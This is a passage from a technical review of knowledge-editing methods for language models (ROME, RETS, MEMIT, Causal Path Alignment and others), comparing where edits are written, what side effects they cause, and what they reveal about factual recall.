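A value of 1 means both losses would push the state in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. In mixed training, agreement on job facts stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 for people whose questions the model later answered correctly. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged while the model learned the biographies. Agreement jumped when training on questions began, but stayed below 0.7.

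The researchers chose the directions in $U$ partly because they separate successful recall from failure, so some of the contrast between right and wrong answers is built into the measure. The input test doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that mixed training prepares the model for questions.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for parameters that both formats had changed substantially. They multiplied each parameter's gradients by the learning rate, summed the results over training for biographies and questions separately, and counted a parameter as shared if it ranked near the top for both. They also searched for a small set of fine-tuned parameters that could restore 92 to 97 percent of the model's performance when placed in the pretrained model. In the mixed Llama model, this set had 5.08 million parameters, about 9.3 percent of which were shared.

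Most of the performance was lost when the researchers reset the shared parameters to their pretrained values and repeated the search without them. They attribute over 59 percent of the performance to these parameters. Accuracy fell by 58.2 percentage points in the Llama model given mixed training, which had 0.47 million shared parameters, and by 27.6 points in the one given two-stage training, which had 0.38 million. They identified the shared parameters from only 20 people, so the exact set may depend on the sample.

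These numbers measure shared parameters, not token routes. Every position uses the same weights, so a shared parameter could help enrich the representation of the name, carry information about the relation or look up the answer at the final token. The results do support the view that successful recall reuses much of the same machinery for biographies and questions.

Weight grafting at single positions could settle this. A researcher could use the fine-tuned values of the shared parameters only at the name, or only at the final token, and see which recovers the answer. Doing this for both training methods would also show whether training order affects the route. Nief and colleagues' evidence for last-token recall comes from something close to mixed training, because their film data combined article-style text with questions. Models that learn the two formats in sequence might behave differently.

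## Editing a fact at the subject token or at the relation token

Knowledge editing needs only one trained version of a model, while weight grafting needs two. It changes a few of the model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers choose which token's internal state should trigger the new answer, so they can write the same false fact at the subject or at the end of the relation and compare what else changes.

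### ROME writes at the last subject token

Meng and colleagues based ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on the idea that an MLP works as a key-value memory. The key $k$ is the activations in the middle of the MLP, and the second weight matrix $W$ turns it into an output $Wk$. An edit has three steps.

1. ROME takes the key $k_*$ from the last subject token. Earlier words affect the state there, so it averages the key over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
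2. It searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

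The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Subtracting the old output from the new one shows what the edit does to any other key $k$:

$$\hat W k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit always adds the same vector, scaled by a factor that is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. The edit's side effects therefore depend largely on which other prompts produce keys similar to the edited one.

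Meng and colleagues tried this edit at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token, and generalization to paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer. At earlier or later tokens, the edit generalized poorly, damaged other facts or did both.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested an attention edit, which fine-tuned the query, key and value weights in layer 33, where attention had its largest tracing effects. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when it saw the original prompt, but still described the tower as a symbol of France when asked what it was. After a ROME edit, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. This fits an account in which the subject's state supplies attributes and late attention only reads them. However, the two edits differed in method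 as well as location, so location may not explain the whole contrast.

### RETS writes at the last relation token

Liu and colleagues moved the edit to the last relation token, which is also the final token in their prompts. Their method, RETS, changes an MLP in a middle-to-late layer (36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, 18 of 28 in GPT-J and 23 of 32 in Llama-2). They chose these layers because they believe the relation's typical answers have accumulated at the token by that point in the network.

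In "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of", the state at "of" can reflect both the relation and the name. But prompts about other people's native languages also produce similar keys there, so a plain ROME-style edit would affect them too. RETS adds a constraint to prevent this:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,\big((C + K_rK_r^{\top})^{-1}k_*\big)^{\top}$$

The key $k_*$ now comes from the last relation token. The columns of $K_r$ are keys from the same position in prompts about other subjects, and $\Lambda$ is rescaled so that $k_*$ still produces $v_*$. The extra term penalizes changes to the output for whatever these keys share, so the edit depends more on what is distinctive about the edited prompt.

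In an invented example with two-entry keys, the first entry represents the relation and the second represents Messi. The edited key is $(1,1)$, the key for another player is $(1,0)$, and $C$ is the identity matrix. Without the constraint, the other player's prompt receives half of the edit. If $K_r$ contains three keys equal to $(1,0)$, adding $K_rK_r^{\top}$ to $C$ raises the top-left entry from 1 to 4. The other player's share falls to $\tfrac14 / (\tfrac14 + 1) = 0.2$, while Messi's prompt still receives the full edit.

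### Results on CounterFact

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 edits in GPT-2 XL, 2,000 in GPT-J and 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and generalization is the same percentage for paraphrases of those prompts. Subject specificity is the percentage of prompts about other subjects on which the correct answer is more probable than the new one. Relation specificity is the percentage of prompts asking a different question about the same subject on which the unedited model's answer is still more probable than the new one, so an unedited model scores 100 by definition.

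| Model and edit | Efficacy | Generalization | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
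| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama-2, unedited | 13.8 | 16.1 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

ROME leaves most facts about other subjects intact but damages other facts about the edited subject. RETS preserves more of those facts, but its scores drop somewhat for other subjects and more for paraphrases. Neither method is better overall, since the average of the four scores is slightly higher for RETS in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 and for ROME in GPT-J.

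An edit can also score well on specificity just because it is weak. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit at the subject over several layers, scores lower than ROME on generalization (79.5 for MEMIT) and higher on relation specificity (61.3). Without its constraint, RETS damages fewer facts about the same subject than ROME does, but far more about other subjects. An edit that was only weaker would damage fewer of both, so the choice of position matters too.

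Liu and colleagues built the constraint from 20,000 prompts in CounterFact, the dataset they also used for testing, so it may protect facts from other sources less well. The constraint also makes the edited model's writing more repetitive. GPT-2 XL's fluency score was 577 with the constraint, 626 without it and 623 with ROME.

### Why each position damages different facts

In one example, Liu and colleagues edit Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, the model completes "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "FC Barcelona". After a ROME edit, it gives "Shanghai Shenhua", a Chinese club, but after a RETS edit it still gives "FC Barcelona".

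ROME's edit applies in full to both questions, because they come after the name and the key at "Messi" is therefore the same. RETS uses the key at the end of the prompt, which differs between the two questions, so it can change one answer without changing the other. The example does not show the damage that RETS tends to do, which would appear in questions about other people's native languages.

| Prompt | ROME's key, at the name | RETS's key, at the end |
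|---|---|---|
| Messi's native language, original wording | Matches | Matches |
| Messi's club | Matches | Differs by relation |
| Messi's native language, other wording | Nearly matches | Differs by wording |
| Another player's native language, original wording | Differs by name | Similar |

Liu and colleagues found that keys at the last relation token had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 among prompts about different subjects with the same relation, but 0.39 among paraphrases. An edit needs the opposite pattern, because it should carry over to paraphrases and not to other subjects. Without the constraint, an edit carries over to both at almost the same rate. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer ranked above the old one on 67 percent of paraphrases and above the correct answer on 65 percent of prompts about other subjects.

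Relation specificity may even understate ROME's damage. In the Messi example, the fact counts as intact if "FC Barcelona" remains more probable than "Chinese", even when "Shanghai Shenhua" is more probable than both.

### Editing the relation when both names are given

Some studies use "relation editing" for a different task, in which the model must name the relation between a given subject and object. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this, RaKE, in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*. An ordinary edit might change the answer to "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is" from Beirut to Manila. RaKE's relation edits instead remove "twin city" as the completion of "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is" and add it as the completion of "The relation between Lyon and Manila is".

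The two kinds of edit describe the same change in the world, so Wei and colleagues expected them to have the same effect. The table shows how often a ROME edit made the desired answer the more probable one.

| Edited question | Model | Score when asked for the object | Score when asked for the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-2 XL | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Object | GPT-J | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| Relation | GPT-2 XL | 27.9 | 100.0 |
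| Relation | GPT-J | 31.0 | 100.0 |

Editing the relation hardly changed the answer about the object. Meng and colleagues reported scores of 22.2 and 16.3 for the unedited models on the same kind of question, so the edits transferred somewhat, mainly in GPT-J.

Transfer in the other direction, from object edits to relation questions, is much weaker than the scores suggest. In GPT-2 XL, object edits made by changing knowledge neurons mostly failed, scoring 30.5 on the object, but the relation score was 83.4. The relation questions therefore seem easy to pass without a successful edit. ROME's object edits also gave the desired relation an average lead of only 0.17 percentage points, compared with 86.7 when ROME edited the relation directly.

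Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, conclude that models store entities and relations separately. They also traced recall with noise on the relation words and concluded that both attention and MLPs store relational knowledge. But the editing results have a simpler explanation. Producing "Manila" from "twin city of Lyon" and producing "twin city" from "Lyon and Manila" are different mappings from input to output, and a model can learn one without learning the other. The reversal curse is a similar failure, and Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits also work in only one direction. RETS still changes the object, so these results are not evidence against RETS or a relation route.

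In a smaller experiment, edits to the relation carried over little to other wordings. Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, tested 560 questions about the relation between two things in a sentence, and took the key from the word "relation" itself. They report that editing layer 5 works better than editing layer 17, ROME's usual layer. Both edits worked almost perfectly on the original wording, but success on paraphrases was 41.1 percent for layer 5 and 40.7 percent for layer 17, a difference of two questions. The unedited model scored 39.3 percent.

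### From a working edit to the place of retrieval

ROME and RETS both achieve almost 100 percent efficacy, though they edit at different tokens and in different layers. If a successful edit showed where the model retrieves a fact, the model would have to retrieve these facts in both places. It might do so, but Hase and colleagues' objection suggests that we can't infer where a model retrieves a fact from where an edit succeeds.

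Their tracing results did not predict where edits worked best, partly because ROME works at almost every layer. In GPT-J, it achieved on average more than 96 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. One can therefore learn very little about a particular layer from a successful edit there.

Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others.

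*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this could happen, starting with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

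Suppose the input is 3 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Patching the third value works, but so does patching along the direction that combines the first two. This changes the hidden values from $(3,0,3)$ to $(4,1,3)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. The patch uses the variation in the first value to activate the second, which is normally unused, so it works without changing the third value, which normally carries the signal.

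The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, where researchers could find a direction in an MLP's activations that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output, and swapping the MLP's entire activation had almost no effect. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resembled these interventions. The paper argues that such edits probably exist in any MLP between two components that pass along the relevant information, whether or not that MLP helps recall the fact. The edits are still legitimate, since their purpose is to change the model.

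### Does the token matter more than the layer?

Hase and colleagues compared layers rather than token positions. They accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. But they point out that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence, since other factors, such as the choice of layer, could affect the averages.

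The editing method is another such factor. Wang and Veitch first tried a standard method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful, and found that editing 16 attention heads chosen for their link to truthfulness worked much better than editing 16 random heads. When they optimised the edits instead, editing a single head could be enough. Of the 24 heads they tried at random, 5 matched fine-tuning across the whole model. These experiments concern truthfulness rather than individual facts, but they show that a location can look special because it suits a particular editing method.

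Without its constraint, RETS produced results that resemble the poor ones Meng and colleagues found at later tokens. Adding the constraint nearly doubled subject specificity in GPT-2 XL at the same token and layer. So part of the disadvantage of later tokens came from how researchers edited them.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly defend using location to guide edits. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that edits guided by such methods often did no better than updating the whole model. They instead looked for MLPs that enrich the subject with the relevant attribute. For athletes, they trained classifiers to find the layers where the sport becomes readable from the model's internal state. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most through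 those components.

The researchers fine-tuned only the chosen weights in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and controlled for the number of weights changed. Edits to the enriching MLPs held up better under multiple-choice questions, and also when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned. Edits in many places can make a new answer override the old one, but the old one may then reappear when the question changes. Whether the old answer stays away is therefore better evidence of where the fact is located than whether the edit works on the original prompt.

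This is evidence that enrichment plays a role in recall, but it does not show that enrichment happens at the subject token, because the edited MLPs also process the final token. Weight grafting could test the two positions separately.

### What the comparison says about the routes

If the objection holds, RETS's success is not evidence that recall happens at the last token, because adding a vector that favours "Chinese" there can change the output without any ordinary recall.

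The different patterns of damage still tell us something about what each state contains. RETS can change Messi's answer without changing everyone else's only if the key at "of" contains something that distinguishes Messi. The constraint's success shows that it does by layer 36 of GPT-2 XL. But selection and last-token recall both predict this, because either an attribute of Messi (under selection) or his name (under last-token recall) has already reached the token.

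ROME's side effects show more about how the model uses the subject. Later layers seem to have combined a change at "Messi" with a question about clubs to produce "Shanghai Shenhua", a club that fits China but that the edit did not insert as an answer. This could be selection, or the sum of a boost for things connected with China and a boost for clubs. The edit also affects free text. Meng and colleagues measured how closely a model's writing about the subject resembles texts about things that really have the new attribute. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, ROME raised this score in GPT-2 XL from 34.7 to 42.0, whereas with RETS it was 32.6, or 34.9 without the constraint. So the model can use an attribute placed at the subject in ways that it does not use an answer inserted at the end of a prompt. This makes the subject route possible for ordinary facts but doesn't establish that the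 model used it for the original answer.

Many of ROME's side effects are also much cruder than the Messi example. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that when GPT-J was asked other questions about the edited subject, it gave the inserted answer an average probability of 48.4 percent and the correct answer 3.3 percent. In such cases, the edit promotes the same word whatever the question, so the relation largely no longer determines which of the subject's attributes the model recalls.

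## How edits make a model rely too much on the subject

If a ROME edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, the model can also complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* traces much of this damage to what it calls attention drift. After the edit, some heads at the final token attend more to the edited name than any head did before, which leaves less attention for the rest of the prompt.

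### Attention drift

The paper uses two tests. The first is a different question about the edited subject. The second puts the edited sentence before a question about another subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". A fact counts as intact if the correct answer is more probable than the inserted one. After edits to GPT-J with ROME, the share of intact facts fell from 79.7 to 11.9 percent in the first test and from 62.0 to 30.4 percent in the second. The share hardly fell for questions about other subjects when the edited subject's name was absent from the prompt.

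To measure drift, the researchers compared the attention weights at the final token before and after the edit. With $W_{l,h}$ for the original weights of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $W^*_{l,h}$ for the new ones,

$$\text{drift} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(W_{l,h}\,\Vert\,W^*_{l,h}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Drift correlated with the inserted answer's probability at 0.62 in the first test and 0.49 in the second. The distance the edit moved the hidden state had much weaker correlations, at 0.31 and 0.01. Changes in attention to the last subject token predicted the errors better than changes in attention to other tokens.

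A strong edit could increase both drift and errors without the drift causing the errors. To test this, the researchers restored the edited model's original attention weights in ten consecutive layers and left everything else as edited. The inserted answer's probability fell by 54 percent in one test and by 90 percent in the other, and the correct answer became more probable in both. The false fact was still present at the subject, so much of the damage comes from how strongly the final token attends to it.

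The drift probably starts in ROME's search for a new MLP output at the subject. That search can make the new answer more likely by changing what later attention heads pass on from the name, or by making the name attract more attention. In 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, the researchers stopped gradients from passing through the attention weights, so the search could no longer optimize for more attention to the name. About half the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95 percent, and the paper calls these facts easy to edit.

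| Facts | Method | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Facts intact in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Unedited | 18.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Easy | ROME | 100.0% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Easy | ROME without the attention gradient | 100.0% | 91.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard | Unedited | 14.3% | 13.6% | 54.5% |
| Hard | ROME | 98.4% | 90.9% | 9.0% |
| Hard | ROME without the attention gradient | 71.4% | 77.2% | 37.7% |

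The easy edits didn't need the extra attention to the subject, but ordinary ROME produced it anyway. For hard facts, the extra attention raised the success rate but also caused more damage. The model may normally rely less on the subject to recall hard facts, so an edit there would have an effect only if the model attended more to the subject, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty on drift to ROME's search. The penalty applies only to heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit, which works better than restraining every head. In GPT-J, it raised the share of intact facts from 11.9 to 27.8 percent in the first test and from 30.4 to 49.4 percent in the second. Success on paraphrases fell only from 99.6 to 96.4 percent, but an edit counts as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. The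 new answer's average probability on paraphrases fell much more, from 76.9 to 53.7 percent.

Even with the penalty, the score on the first test stayed far below the unedited model's 79.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the edit also erases or obscures other knowledge about the subject, which correcting attention would not restore.

### Why the search can ignore the relation

The group that built RETS attributes the problem to shortcut learning, in which training finds an easier solution than the intended one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Path Alignment*, point to the loss that ROME minimises when it searches for the subject's new output $v$:

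$$\mathcal L(v) = -\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(o^*\mid v, p_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer, and the prompts $p_t$ repeat one sentence with different text in front. If the edit makes Lionel Messi a citizen of Germany, every prompt asks about his citizenship. A vector that produces "Germany" whenever Messi is mentioned therefore scores as well as one that produces it only for citizenship. The last term limits changes to the model's general description of Messi, but it doesn't check his club or his family. Liu and colleagues define the shortcut as an edit after which the answer hardly depends on the relation $r$ once the subject $s$ is known:

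$$P(o^*\mid s,r) \approx P(o^*\mid s)$$

They support this with gradients and causal tracing over 100 edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. During the search, gradients were large at both the last subject token and the last relation token, which they take as a sign that the search could have used either. But the last relation token is usually also the final token, where a large gradient is expected anyway.

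In the tracing experiment, the subject's effect grew far more after editing than the relation's. For the mother tongue of the actor Danielle Darrieux, the largest effect of restoring an MLP output at the subject rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Some of that rise follows from how ROME edits the model. It makes its change at this same position and makes the new answer nearly certain, so there is more probability to recover than there was for the original fact.

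The behaviour of edited models gives clearer evidence of this reliance on the subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured how probable an inserted answer becomes on questions that share only the subject or only the relation of the edited fact. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the inserted answer's average probability was 54.2 percent on other questions about the same subject, but only 2.5 percent on the same question about other subjects. Its probability also rose from 0.27 percent to 41 percent on questions that needed a further step. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended.

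Negation looks like an even simpler test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed Darrieux's mother language from French to English, then ended the prompt with "is not". Across nine editing methods, Llama-3-8B gave the inserted answer to 67 to 77 percent of negated CounterFact prompts and 96 to 98 percent of ordinary ones. On another dataset, it did so for only 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts, so the failure is not universal.

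They conclude that the words between the subject and the answer contribute little. This doesn't follow for the relation, because a model that correctly selects Darrieux's language and then overlooks "not" would also produce "English". Their true-or-false test is stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-7B judged the edited statement correctly in only 27 to 37 percent of CounterFact cases, although most of the same edits had succeeded when the model had to complete the sentence. The edits often made a word more likely without making the model treat the statement as true.

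### One edit through the relation

Causal Path Alignment replaces ROME's single search with two. An example is editing Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, to complete the prompt "Lionel Messi is a citizen of" with "Germany".

1. As in ROME, the method takes the key for "Messi" from an early MLP, here in layer 6.
2. It then turns to the last relation token, "of", at layer 11. Without changing any weights, it adjusts the state there until the later layers predict "Germany". A penalty keeps the other predictions close to the original ones. The result is a target state, $h_r^*$.
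3. With the target fixed, it searches for an output $v$ at "Messi" that makes the state at "of" come out as close to the target as possible:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \big\lVert F(v,p) - h_r^*\big\rVert$$

4. Finally, ROME's usual weight update makes the key for "Messi" produce $v^*$.

$F(v,p)$ is the state the model computes at "of" in layer 11 when the subject's MLP output is $v$. The second search does not optimize the probability of "Germany", so a vector does not score better just because late heads can extract "Germany" directly from the name.

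The derivation assumes that the answer depends on the subject only through the state at "of". The method does not enforce this, because heads after layer 11 can still attend to "Messi". The second search also contains no questions about other relations. We therefore need to measure whether the edit affects only citizenship.

The table compares ROME with and without the new search. The last two columns give average probabilities on the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

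| Model | Method | Relation specificity | Inserted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 45.7 | 39.1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | With two searches | 72.2 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 52.8 | 53.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-J | With two searches | 83.5 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 70.7 | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With two searches | 92.2 | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 56.9 | 18.1% | 9.4% |
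| Qwen2.5-14B | With two searches | 84.5 | 6.9% | 12.7% |

The inserted answer becomes much less probable on prompts where it is wrong, and the edits still succeed on 96 to 100 percent of the original prompts. But the probability of the correct answer hardly recovers, and in two models it falls slightly. Relation specificity compares the two answers, so it can rise a lot just because the wrong one has become less probable.

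Both searches are necessary. An edit based on the first alone lowered subject specificity to roughly 20 to 35 percent, much as RETS does without its constraint. In GPT-J, choosing a deeper layer for the target state tended to protect other relations better but made the edit generalise less well to paraphrases. The method does worse on prompts phrased as questions, where its success rate in GPT-J was 87.1 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for ROME.

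Liu and colleagues' description of the result as a return to the model's normal causal path is doubtful. Their method requires the subject to shape the answer at layer 11 of 28, but in Agarwal's swap experiments, the subject's identity reached the final token only in the second half of the layers. The method may instead have created a new, earlier path that happens to cause less damage.

### Several edits to one subject

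A ROME edit is also fragile when another edit concerns the same subject. Suppose a researcher first changes LeBron James's team from the Lakers to the Warriors, then changes his citizenship from the USA to England. The key comes from "James" both times, so it is nearly identical. After the first edit the MLP turns this key into $v_1$, and after the second it turns it into $v_2$:

$$W_1k_* = v_1 \qquad\qquad W_2k_* = v_2$$

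One vector can carry several attributes, so $v_2$ could contain both changes. But the second search is scored only on citizenship, so preserving the team does not improve its score.

Making both edits together doesn't solve the problem. MEMIT fits a batch of edits by least squares. If two keys are identical and we ignore the term that protects other knowledge, the best fit is the average, $(v_1+v_2)/2$, so each change has about half its intended strength.

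Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark to measure this interference, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each. They tested six editing methods in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, scored substantially lower when all the edits were about one subject than when each was about a different one. To check whether later edits caused the drop, they ran sequences of edits in which the first and last either shared a subject or did not. The models retained the first edit much less well when the last one had the same subject.

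They also measured the similarity of the keys directly, using pairs of MEMIT edits in GPT-J. When both edits were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded less often than in pairs about different subjects. This fits the shared-key explanation. It is only weak evidence about ordinary recall, because pretraining can spread a person's attributes over many layers and learns them together.

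### When the old answer returns

Sometimes the edited subject has too little influence. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3-8B so that it named Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edit worked on the plain prompt. When the researchers put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, the model went back to answering Biden, a failure they call superficial editing.

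The researchers tried three kinds of text before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. With AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT, the old answer returned in 72.5, 68.2 and 34.5 percent of cases respectively. With ROME, it returned in 55.0, 61.7 and 38.4 percent. They built the dataset from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so these rates don't apply to edits in general.

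The edit may have changed the subject route but left a second route to the old fact intact, and some evidence seems to support this. At the last subject token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, so the model was not rebuilding "Biden" there. The old answer appeared at the final token in late layers, where particular attention heads wrote it. Switching off the most prominent of these heads after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 percent.

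Xie and colleagues then split these heads' output matrices into separate directions and picked the few that contributed most to the old answer. For one head in layer 27, combining the top 5 percent of directions put the old answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64 percent of cases, while the new answer was among them in 5 percent. They take this to mean that the directions encode the original knowledge.

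A simpler possible explanation is that the late heads are just copying "Biden" from the prompt, since all three kinds of added text name or describe the old answer. A head that copies names also needs output directions that can write them, so choosing the directions that most favour "Biden" would turn up ones that decode to "Biden" even if the head contained no association between Biden and the presidency.

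Part of the effect also seems to occur because the edit is only partly applied. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the new answer was less probable at the last subject token when the added text was present. Text before the name changes the hidden state at the name and can change the key that ROME's update depends on, so the update may apply at less than full strength. That would weaken the new answer, "Trump", and make the model more likely to output a copied "Biden".

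So the experiment doesn't establish an unedited second route. A useful control would name a third person, such as Barack Obama. If the model then answered "Obama", copying would be enough to explain the failure. If it answered "Biden" even though the prompt didn't mention or describe him, the old association must have survived somewhere. Guo and colleagues' retraining test is better evidence that old facts survive, though it doesn't show at which token the model retrieves them.

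### Methods that fail in other ways

Some editing methods appear to keep the model from relying too much on the subject. Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show the extent to which they actually do. The figures are the inserted answer's average probability on questions where it is wrong.

| Method | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5% | 0.3% |
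| ROME | 35.4% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT | 22.7% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| MEND | 10.4% | 12.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning has the opposite problem. It spreads the new answer mainly to other subjects with the same relation. MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, spreads it about equally to other subjects with the same relation and to other relations of the same subject. Fine-tuning with limited weight changes appears to cause almost no spread, but Zhang and colleagues caution that both this method and MEND often fail on paraphrases of the edited fact, and an edit the model barely learns would spread little anyway.

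For repeated edits, Duan and colleagues found that fine-tuning, MEND and edits to knowledge neurons were hardly affected by whether the edits shared a subject, but these methods were also weaker overall. Changing the type of editor does not guarantee that other facts about the subject survive. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* reports that in GPT-J, MEND and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, each left only about a quarter of those facts intact.

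Editing a model on longer passages can instead make its recall of a fact depend on the text that came before that fact in training. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines methods that train a model to predict a new text token by token. The edited models recalled facts from later in the text less well, and putting the original preceding text back in the prompt restored recall. Without that text, naming the subject and asking the question was often not enough.
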